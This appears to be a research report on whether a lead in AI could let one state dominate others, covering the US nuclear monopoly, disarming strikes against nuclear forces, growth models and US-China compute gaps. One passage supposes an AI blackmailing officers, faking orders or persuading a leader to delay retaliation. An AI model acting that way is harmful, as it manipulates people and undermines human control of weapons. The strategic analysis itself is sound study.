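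The combined yield of American warheads rose about half a millionfold between 1945 and 1960, from 0.04 megatons to more than 20,000. Yet by the mid-1950s, Holloway writes, leaders on each side understood that a nuclear war was unacceptable. Once both could destroy the other's cities, extra megatons added little advantage. There is no such obvious point at which more AI stops helping, and a lead may compound because AI, unlike bombs, can help design its successors. AI can also be multiplied faster. The United States needed four years to go from 2 warheads to 170, but a developer can run another copy of a model as soon as it has the chips. Robots and factories would still take time to build, so physical weapons could accumulate slowly, as the nuclear arsenal did at first.

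Unlike the bomb, which did almost nothing for the American economy, AI is useful in nearly every kind of work. An AI leader could therefore grow richer from its lead and spend the money on extending it. Pruet and colleagues argue that general advances have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Their examples include the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. It was built for trade, but it also allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them. But civilian use also spreads the technology, because companies sell it abroad and some publish their models openly, whereas the state isolated the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

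The United States did try to block the Soviet nuclear programme. It worked with Britain to buy up uranium supplies around the world, and from 1946 it joined its allies in restricting exports of equipment that could help produce uranium. It had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with only 1% or 2%. The controls made the Soviet project harder, but they also made the CIA overconfident, because its analysts mistook a shortage of good ore for a shortage of all ore. A country that restricts chips today could make the same mistake if its rival learns to manage with worse ones. Still, advanced chips may be harder to replace than ore, because a country has to learn how to make them rather than just dig for them. A leader in AI might also be able to sabotage a rival's computers secretly, whereas Truman's only forceful way to stop the Soviet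 programme was war.

### Two readings of one case

This case gives the sceptics some support. The monopoly lasted 49 months, and the United States missed several of the steps that lead to lasting dominance. It was slow to turn its science into a usable force, that force could not have won a war by itself, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The end of the monopoly also made less difference than many had feared. By the end of 1949 the Soviets had produced enough plutonium for only two more bombs, against 170 American warheads. The American lead in numbers kept growing for years without becoming a decisive advantage.

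The other reading is that the United States was unusually restrained and had unusually few bombs. A ruler with 5,000 warheads in 1946, accurate missiles to carry them and no fear of public opinion might have disarmed everyone else. Stalin did not rely on American restraint. After the Soviet test, he said that if it had come a year or 18 months later, the Americans might have "tested" a bomb on his country.

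It is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from democracy and how much from weakness. Truman's government had used the bomb on two cities in 1945, so elections and public opinion did not rule out its use. During the monopoly, the United States gave up little by holding back, because an attack would probably have failed. The Korean War, which began in 1950, is a slightly better test because scarcity was no longer the main reason for restraint. The United States had 299 warheads that year and 438 the next, and Truman still did not seriously consider using them, although Chinese troops had driven back the American-led army. But allies objected, the battlefield offered few good targets, and an attack on China could have widened the war, so this case cannot isolate the effect of democratic government either.

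*Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) warns that studying nuclear history poses severe methodological problems and calls for humility. The American monopoly disproves the idea that the sole owner of a revolutionary weapon always comes to dominate, but a single case cannot disprove the claim that such an owner sometimes could. Amodei and Bostrom need only this weaker claim for their arguments.

One case can still shift the odds. If someone thinks it equally likely that sole owners go on to dominate 80% of the time or only 20% of the time, one failure should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 80%, provided that the bomb and AI are the same kind of case. If they see only an even chance that the bomb is relevant to AI, their confidence should rise to 65%.

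The present may resemble the late 1950s and early 1960s, when two nuclear-armed superpowers were racing each other, more than the years of American monopoly. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) prefers this later period in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, and concludes that Washington and Beijing should negotiate AI arms control. It fits 2026 better because Chinese models are months behind American ones and nobody has a monopoly. The late 1940s would become the closer match only if one country's lead grew so large that its rival's AI no longer mattered.

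## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed state

An authoritarian state with the world's best AI would still face American, British and French nuclear weapons. To prevent retaliation, it would have to destroy nearly all of these weapons at once, block the order to fire them, shoot down the surviving missiles, or influence the people who decide whether to fire. Nobody has tried this against a real arsenal, so the evidence comes from physics, engineering and cost estimates.

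Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that all three may be infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. Fearon, in the Perry World House volume, thinks a state that took enough care over its forces could thwart almost anything short of mind control.

Some nuclear weapons are already easy to destroy. A missile in an underground silo cannot move, so an attacker only has to land a warhead close enough. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making it easier to disarm a nuclear state. Their Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimated that one warhead from an American submarine had a 9% chance of destroying a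 hardened silo in 1985 and a 90% chance by 2017. At the 2017 rate, two warheads would have a 99% chance of destroying the silo if their failures were independent.

The defender could fire its silo missiles before the attack landed, but it might have very little time. Pimpale (*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, 2026) notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path can travel 2,000 km in 10 minutes. Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads, so Pimpale thinks a disarming strike could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make a government more willing to consider one. A secure deterrent therefore depends mostly on weapons that an attacker cannot locate.

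### Finding submarines

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why submarines are hard to find in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the sea distorts it and shipping adds more noise every year. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean.

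AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from different sensors. Sonar could pick up sound, a magnetic detector could detect a steel hull, and a radar satellite could spot the slight wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Pimpale imagines large fleets of radar satellites, plus others that would fire pulses of light into the sea and, in clear weather, could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Since the satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, underwater drones would then have to follow it.

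Today's underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves. If submarines had 30 million square miles to hide in and a drone could detect one from 5 miles away, watching the whole area at once would take about 380,000 drones. Better sensors with a range of 50 miles would reduce that to about 3,800. But the magnetic disturbance from a hull fades with roughly the cube of distance, so a magnetic detector would have to be a thousand times as sensitive to reach ten times as far, and background noise could cancel much of the gain.

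AI might make such improvements come much sooner. Pruet and colleagues suppose that undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 it would then have made a century of progress at the usual pace, about 50 years more than it would otherwise make before America's new missile submarines are due to retire. One possible route is superconductors, which can be used to make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors. AI has shown some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be more practical at sea, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in February 2026.

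Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. If AI made technological progress ten times faster, 20 years of progress would take two. A defender with good enough AI could also speed up its own technology. A navy cannot replace its submarines every two years, but it can add decoys much faster. It could jam the attacker's sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a more unusual suggestion to move some submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior, where foreign navies could not follow.

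Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. But Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines sail straight into the open ocean. This precedent is therefore better evidence that a democracy could find an autocracy's submarines than the reverse. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable.

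The American submarine fleet matters most if China takes the lead in AI. An attacker would have to find every submarine in it, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Britain's nuclear deterrent depends entirely on submarines, so an attacker that could find them could disarm Britain without solving any other part of the problem.

### Tracking launchers on land

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. The United States, Britain and France do not, so finding such trucks matters more to an American attempt to disarm China than to a Chinese attempt to disarm the United States. The example still shows how a contest between hiding and searching might go.

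The trucks move between tunnels, bridges and camouflage nets, often at night or under cloud. Radar satellites work in the dark and through cloud, and AI could search their images far faster than human analysts can. States could train it on photographs of the trucks, which China displays in parades. An approximate position would be enough, because the attacker could bombard the area around it with nuclear warheads. A truck that has driven at 30 miles an hour for 20 minutes since the last sighting could be anywhere within 10 miles, an area of about 314 square miles. If it can drive at 60 miles an hour, the area is four times as large. The truck also keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in flight.

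Many of the countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentions putting netting over roads and building dummy launchers, and in a crisis the defender could attack the satellites. A state does not need advanced AI to do these things, although it may need to know what the attacker's AI can detect.

### The limits of combining data

Both searches depend on merging data from many sensors. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that no computer can be counted on to do this well enough for a disarming strike. Lin (2025) sets out two reasons in a review of Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

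One problem is that some of the data will be wrong, and the enemy will have planted some of it. To decide which data to ignore, a computer needs a theory of which sources are reliable, and it cannot get that theory from the same doubtful data. Geist said in an interview broadcast by the radio station KBIA (2023) that nobody can "make up for knowledge you don't have just by buying a bigger computer."

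The other reason is that the calculation can grow too fast as objects are added. If 20 objects on a map could each be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations. With 40 objects, there are about a trillion. A computer can often avoid checking every combination, but in the hardest cases nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows, so the launchers may move before the computer finishes, making its answer useless.

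Lin notes that this result covers only the worst cases, and that an approximate answer often takes far less work. Neither point helps the attacker much, because the defender will try to create the worst case, and an approximate answer that misses one submarine could lose the attacker a city. But the theory doesn't prove that finding a dozen particular submarines is one of the hard cases. Winter-Levy calls the technical problems very difficult but would not necessarily call them unsolvable, as Geist does.

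Geist's more practical argument is that AI can also help the side that is hiding. His book describes "fog-of-war machines", which, according to Insight Turkey, combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to confuse an enemy. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) had already argued in *Military Deception* that the technology of misdirection was winning. Lin adds that defenders know their own forces and can test tricks against a simulated attack, while the attacker must plan without knowing which tricks it will meet.

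### The odds of destroying everything

Even a very reliable weapon is likely to miss at least one target when there are many. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for how much a government would have to gain from a disarming attack for the attack to make sense. Leaving out the cost of mounting the attack, the gain must be at least *D*(1 − *π*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance of complete success and *D* is the damage from retaliation.

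| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Smallest prize that justifies the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 1.7 times the damage |
| 99.9% | 90% | About a tenth of the damage |
| 99.99% | 99% | About a hundredth of the damage |

The formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a government that waits is safe. A government that expected an enemy attack would be willing to strike first at worse odds.

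The table also assumes that failures are independent, but many would have a common cause. Suppose the attacker's system destroys each launcher 99.9% of the time when it works as expected, but there is a 10% chance that the defender has found a way to fool it, in which case it destroys only half of them. The chance of complete success then falls from 90% to 81%. More reliable missiles could never raise it above 90%, because the remaining risk comes from a trick the attacker doesn't know about. If the trick works, about 50 launchers survive, compared with one or two when the attack fails for other reasons.

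Shared causes of failure can also help the attacker. Averaged over both cases, the system in this example destroys about 95% of launchers. If its failures were independent, it would have only about a 0.5% chance of destroying all of them. Shared causes concentrate the failures in a few disastrous outcomes, which makes a perfect strike more likely.

An attacker would find it hard to tell which of these situations it was in. Fearon notes that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Parts of it are easier to test. A navy could try its sensors on its own submarines, or predict when a rival's submarines would return to port and see whether they did. But it could not find out whether the rival was saving a better decoy for wartime. Lalwani asks whether an American president would trust an AI system that reported the location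 of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would then risk the country's survival on that report.

Experts disagree about whether a disarming strike has to destroy every warhead. If a strike destroys 90% of a 300-warhead arsenal, 30 warheads remain, which many academics think is easily enough to deter anyone. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from a Japanese defence institute, describes the optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. According to Winter-Levy, American policy has long taken the other side and treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20.

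### Shooting down the survivors

With missile defence, a first strike could succeed without destroying every launcher. Suppose an attack destroys each of 100 launchers with 99% probability, and a defence stops each surviving missile with 90% probability. If each launcher has one missile with one warhead, each has a one in a thousand chance of getting a warhead through. The defence raises the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation from 37% to 90%. But if a submarine with 200 warheads survived, about 20 of them would get through the same defence.

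Even a 90% success rate would be a great achievement, because the defence would have less than half an hour to track what might be hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound and to tell the warheads from the decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. AI could improve tracking and the design of interceptors, but a rival could stage misleading missile tests so that the AI learned to recognise the wrong things.

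Pimpale thinks AI could make defence affordable. In one illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker and can't keep up. If the leader's AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would spend only a tenth as much as the attacker, and could keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

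But the example requires the price to fall a hundredfold, and Pimpale predicts a fall of about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall would be difficult. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI made both free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of their current level. Pimpale expects AI to make components cheaper too. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 even though its parts cost a few thousand. But a tenfold fall would also require large savings on materials and factory work.

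A state that could no longer rely on missiles would look for other ways to deliver its bombs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) finds that the missile's effect on stability is ambiguous. Launching it early in a crisis could protect it from attack, but the other side might take the launch as the start of a war. The paper also notes that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate.

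Fearon suggests that a state could even smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. AI might help border guards find them, but the enemy could never be sure it had found them all. Such a deterrent would be extremely dangerous in peacetime, since thieves might steal a device or an accident might set one off.

### Blocking the order to retaliate

An attacker could try to disable the network that controls the weapons rather than the weapons themselves. The US network includes more than 150 systems, among them satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. AI would not make those bunkers easier to destroy, but it might find a way into the network's software.

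Fearon proposes air-gapping the most important systems, which means keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks. Some orders still have to travel by radio, and he suggests protecting these with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. An attacker might get around an air gap by recruiting an insider or tampering with equipment before delivery, but it would need to keep that access undetected. It could test its software only on a copy of the network, and the real network's details are secret.

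Pimpale also doubts that an attacker could take over such systems outright, and expects AI to be more useful for causing confusion and delay. If the attack on warning satellites that Amodei describes succeeded, the victim might not know to fire its silo missiles in time, but its submarines could still retaliate later. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister saying what to do if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack would therefore have to be part of a much larger attack that destroyed the weapons before communications recovered.

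Manipulating people could be more effective. An AI might blackmail an officer, fake an order or convince a president that a warning of incoming missiles was false. Fearon concedes that he has no answer if AI can brainwash the people in the chain of command, although he adds that the world might then have much bigger problems than nuclear weapons. Blackmail is less powerful, because the attacker would have to reach enough people to stop every part of the retaliation, and one of them might report it. The national leader is a more worrying target. If only one person can order a launch, persuading that person to hesitate for ten minutes might spare the attacker from having to manipulate many others. Automatic retaliation would remove this weakness but could start a war by mistake.

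### Whether the defender has time

Most of these countermeasures work only if the threatened state adopts them before the attack. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If adaptation lags, even for a year or two, the state leading in AI might have a chance to strike.

A rival that saw tens of thousands of interceptors go into orbit could respond by building more missiles, but it could not see an AI suddenly become much better at reading satellite images. The most dangerous surprise might therefore come from new software that analyses data from existing sensors. This software could expose mobile launchers more easily than submarines, because satellites already collect many pictures of roads but very little information from deep water.

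The victim's wealth and size also matter. Lieber and Press expect the strongest nuclear states to keep their forces secure while weaker ones struggle. If China led in AI, the United States might afford more submarines and decoys, but Britain would find that harder. Some precautions would also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy's examples are driving nuclear missiles around faster and letting more junior officers launch them.

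### Contests of strength and auctions of risk

Fearon argues that even if the state leading in AI became much richer and had far better conventional weapons, it could not conquer a rival whose nuclear deterrent survived. A state once had to defeat an army before it could destroy the cities behind it, but a state with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even if it is losing the war.

Fearon uses North Korea as an example. Winter-Levy estimates that the American and South Korean economies together are already about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet the United States has not persuaded it to give up its nuclear weapons. The case is an imperfect test, because North Korea's conventional missiles could also do terrible damage to Seoul.

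In Fearon's auction of nuclear risk, the state willing to accept the higher risk of war wins, regardless of how many tanks each side has. Suppose one state would lose 10 units by backing down and 100 in a nuclear war. It should accept up to a 10% risk of war before giving way. If its rival would lose 30 by backing down and also 100 in a war, the rival should accept up to 30% and will win the auction.

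AI could change how much risk of war each state will accept, even if it makes neither invulnerable. Suppose a partly successful strike and better missile defence would reduce the first state's losses in a war from 100 to 25. It should then accept up to a 40% risk, which is now more than its rival would accept. An imperfect ability to disarm an enemy could therefore be very useful in a crisis. It would still be of little use for conquest, because a government facing the end of its rule would accept almost any risk.

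### What nuclear weapons do not protect

Most democracies have no nuclear weapons. Some rely on an American promise to defend them, but a threat to risk nuclear war for another country is harder to believe than a threat to risk it for one's own. Taiwan has no firm promise. If Beijing cares more about the island than Washington does, it has an advantage in a contest over who will risk more, even without AI. Fearon also thinks AI could help a state seize disputed border territory that a nuclear-armed owner does not consider vital. He recommends hiding conventional missiles and moving them around, as is done with nuclear ones, so that an attacker could not destroy them all in the first hours of a war.

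A country without nuclear protection can still be hard to control. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Those examples would be less reassuring if machines could do the work of an occupying army.

Amodei also worries about a takeover with no clear moment for a nuclear response. Suppose a foreign government spent ten years using AI to discredit its critics in a democracy, spread propaganda and help its friends into office. No single step would justify a nuclear war, and by the end those friends would control the missiles. Fearon doubts that AI could unite a population behind one message and thinks it more likely to spread division and distrust. Even that could leave a country too divided to respond to a threat. Winter-Levy says that states have a very poor record of using sanctions, propaganda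 and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear powers. But that record comes from attempts to force governments to change their policies, so it is weaker evidence about whether an outsider could gradually change who governs.

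## Whether a lead in AI widens or closes: growth models and measured gaps

A state that is behind in AI can protect its weapons only if it adapts before the leader strikes, so its chances of doing so depend heavily on how far behind it is and whether the gap is growing. Analysts usually measure the gap in months, but gaps of the same length can have very different consequences.

Capability here means the amount of useful work that AI can do on a given set of chips. If capability grows 3-fold a year, a front-runner six months ahead has AI about 1.7 times (the square root of 3) as capable as the laggard's. If it grows 30-fold a year, the same six-month lead makes the front-runner's AI about 5.5 times as capable.

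| Length of the lead | Ratio at 3-fold growth a year | Ratio at 30-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 1 year | 3 | 30 |
| 2 years | 9 | 900 |

A lead can therefore widen or vanish even if the laggard follows the same path with the same delay. Suppose growth jumps from 3-fold to 30-fold a year when AI takes over AI research, stays there for a year, and then stops at some limit. If the laggard is six months behind, the ratio between the two would climb from 1.7 to 5.5 over the first six months after the jump, stay there for another six, and then fall to 1 as the laggard reached the same limit. The front-runner would have an unusually large lead for less than 18 months, and would have to use that time to make its advantage last.

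### When progress speeds itself up

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

growth in *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* is how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. If *r* is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, and a laggard on the same path stays behind by the same ratio. If *r* is below 1, percentage growth slows and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If *r* is above 1, percentage growth keeps rising, and the equation gives infinite capability on a particular date. As the front-runner approached that date, its lead would grow without limit. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, so the question is how far AI would follow the curve before something stopped it.

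When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *r* is 1 + λ − β, where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If β is 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.8 and progress slows. Whether a lead widens rapidly or fades therefore depends on fairly small differences in λ and β, which nobody can measure well.

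The philosopher David Thorstad expects accelerating growth in AI capability to fade. Rendall and colleagues suggest that his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) may be one of the two strongest pieces against an intelligence explosion. He argues partly that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that one slow stage of development can hold up all the others, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

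Ord's paper contains a reply to the chess example. Chess ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, but each equal step in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so progress measured by odds is exponential. Neither scale is the correct one, so a graph of test scores can't show whether AI is accelerating in the sense that matters for the balance of power. The useful scale would be how often the better AI beats the worse one in a real contest, and nobody has that data.

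Ord has a different reason to doubt the most extreme outcome. An AI has to build its successor before the successor can help, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. He retells a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. In the last few weeks, the leader's advantage over a rival six months behind would grow without limit.

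But if no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a training run or a chip factory can't go any faster, speed settles at four doublings a year, or 16-fold growth. A rival six months behind is then always two doublings behind, so the front-runner's computers stay four times as fast. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, and proves that it would prevent growth from reaching infinity by a fixed date, however large each improvement is. This makes an ever-growing lead less likely, but still allows a very large one. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

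It would be hard to tell which of these was happening. If capability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, many people would think it was exploding towards infinity, but Ord shows that slower patterns fit the same numbers. He recommends that governments consider making AI companies report their generation times. A worried rival could also use this information to judge how quickly AI was advancing, although the front-runner might prefer not to share it.

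Revenue and user feedback can also widen a lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies that keep their models closed could pull ahead by training them directly on feedback from users. Revenue also pays for more chips, and Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. This kind of compounding doesn't require automated researchers, so it could already be happening.

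### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could gain a decisive advantage by growing faster than others, without threatening anyone. In his basic model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, because AI lets it turn output into more labour, which produces more output. If a country twice as large as its neighbour starts out growing at 4% a year, the neighbour starts at 2%. The larger economy is six times the size of the smaller one after 20 years and 26 times the size after 24. If both economies grew at the same rate, the larger would still be twice the size.

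Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow all the others. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might give a country that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable change would give the United States about 70%. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge expansion of industry.

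The objection that worries Davidson most is that the leader's technology would spread to other countries. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. The leading country could forbid its companies from selling AI abroad, but they would lose a great deal of money, and foreign competitors might take the business. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

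An authoritarian government might find that effort easier than Washington would, since it can order its companies not to sell. It would still need things it can't make at home. Davidson gives the example of chips, whose supply chain has essential steps in many countries. He thinks a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third for a while. A government might accept that loss in return for dominance if economies were doubling every few weeks by then, but at today's growth rates the loss would be catastrophic for the government that chose it.

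### How a laggard keeps up

Copying can stop a state with slower research from falling ever further behind. If the laggard's own research goes half as fast as the front-runner's, it falls another six months behind every year without copying. But the further behind it is, the more there is to copy. If copying recovers a period as long as the current gap each year, the gap settles at six months, where the yearly gain from copying equals the loss from slower research. In general, the gap settles at (1 − *s*)/*c* years, where *s* is the laggard's own research speed as a share of the front-runner's and *c* is the share of the gap that copying recovers in a year.

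| Laggard's own speed | Share of the gap recovered by copying each year | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|
| Half the front-runner's | All of it | 6 months |
| A tenth | All of it | 11 months |
| Half | A quarter | 2 years |
| A tenth | A quarter | 3.6 years |

In this model, the front-runner gains more by blocking copying than by speeding up its own research. A steady gap is also weak evidence of how good the laggard's own research is, because a laggard that copies a lot can keep the gap steady even if its research is much weaker.

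Some copying is open. Davidson notes that when OpenAI announced o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, a single published graph made the method much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

Distillation is a more direct method, in which the laggard puts a very large number of questions to the stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and cites a former researcher at the Chinese company ByteDance who called it a shortcut that spares companies from building their own data. Distillation also requires chips, so a chip shortage limits it. It is better for following a leader than for overtaking one, because the laggard's model mostly learns what the stronger model can already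 do.

Chinese companies also get hold of American chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting chips abroad is simpler, because American export law restricts their sale but not their remote use. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

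Theft could close the gap in one step, as the Soviet case suggested, and Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think spying would make any lead short-lived. But Bostrom argued that automating the research might make spying harder, and one commenter agreed in a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the online forum LessWrong. Somebody could still break into the computers that store the model's weights, although the commenter expects a front-runner with better AI to defend them well too.

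Most of these channels exist because American companies publish research, sell access to their models and compete for customers. A front-runner that kept its best AI secret and used it only for the state would offer rivals much less to copy. The leading Chinese companies currently let anyone download many of their models, but Anthropic says they have begun to keep their best ones to themselves.

### Months behind in models

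Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this comparison is a rough stand-in for the gap between the two countries.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the first closed model reaching a given benchmark score and the first open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, while the American company Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. American companies that publish their models are therefore further from the frontier than their Chinese counterparts, which suggests that part of the gap Raschka measured is between open and closed models rather than between countries.

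The research group Epoch AI measured an average gap of three months in 2025, using an index that combines many tests. For the first months of 2026, it found a gap of four months, about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap in cyber operations looks wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines results from cybersecurity tests and finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short, narrow tasks it did about as well as an Anthropic model from four months earlier, but on longer attacks against simulated networks it only matched one from seven months earlier. For open-weight models from most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to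 ten months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, then performed about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That is a gap of about five months.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far weaker models trail the best ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine tests whose questions are public with eight whose questions are private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train models on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, which raises their scores. American companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models may be larger than outsiders can measure, though any secret Chinese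 models would make it smaller.

None of these series shows a gap growing quickly. This is only weak evidence against strong compounding so far. The measurements cover just the last few years, and two states on the same accelerating path would also stay the same number of months apart.

### Years behind in chips

Compute is harder to hide than a model, and China's gap in compute is much larger than its gap in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much heat the buildings can remove, and so how much electricity the computers inside can use. They left out one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips, which run very hot. Water vapour and the blurred colours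 of moving fans showed which buildings were in use.

Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's sales over time that Horinger's working buildings held about 105,000 Huawei 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip first shipped in 2022 that analysts use as a unit. That is about 7% of what Colossus 2 has, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate's 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

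The world's largest data centre in August 2024 had 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so by this measure the Chinese site Horinger is two years behind. The computing capacity of the world's largest site has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If that projection is right and the doubling continues until then, Horinger will have about 3% as much compute as the world's largest site.

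Production figures show a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also far more powerful, so Huawei's total comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, or just under 4%. Epoch based its Huawei estimate on memory supply, because each chip needs fast memory and China makes very little of the best kind. A stockpile of foreign memory has helped, but Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

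These are comparisons of peak speed on paper, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips do worse in practice because their software is less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, Huawei sent its own engineers to help and they still could not complete a run. Other measures are kinder to China:

| Measure | China | United States | China as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of AI chips in 2026, Huawei and Nvidia (H100-equivalents) | 0.88 million | 23 million | 4% |
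| A leading AI data centre (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | About 1.1 million | 7% |
| Share of the world's AI compute delivered since 2022 | About 10% | 72% | 14% |
| All data centres, for AI and other uses (gigawatts) | 24 | 56 | 43% |

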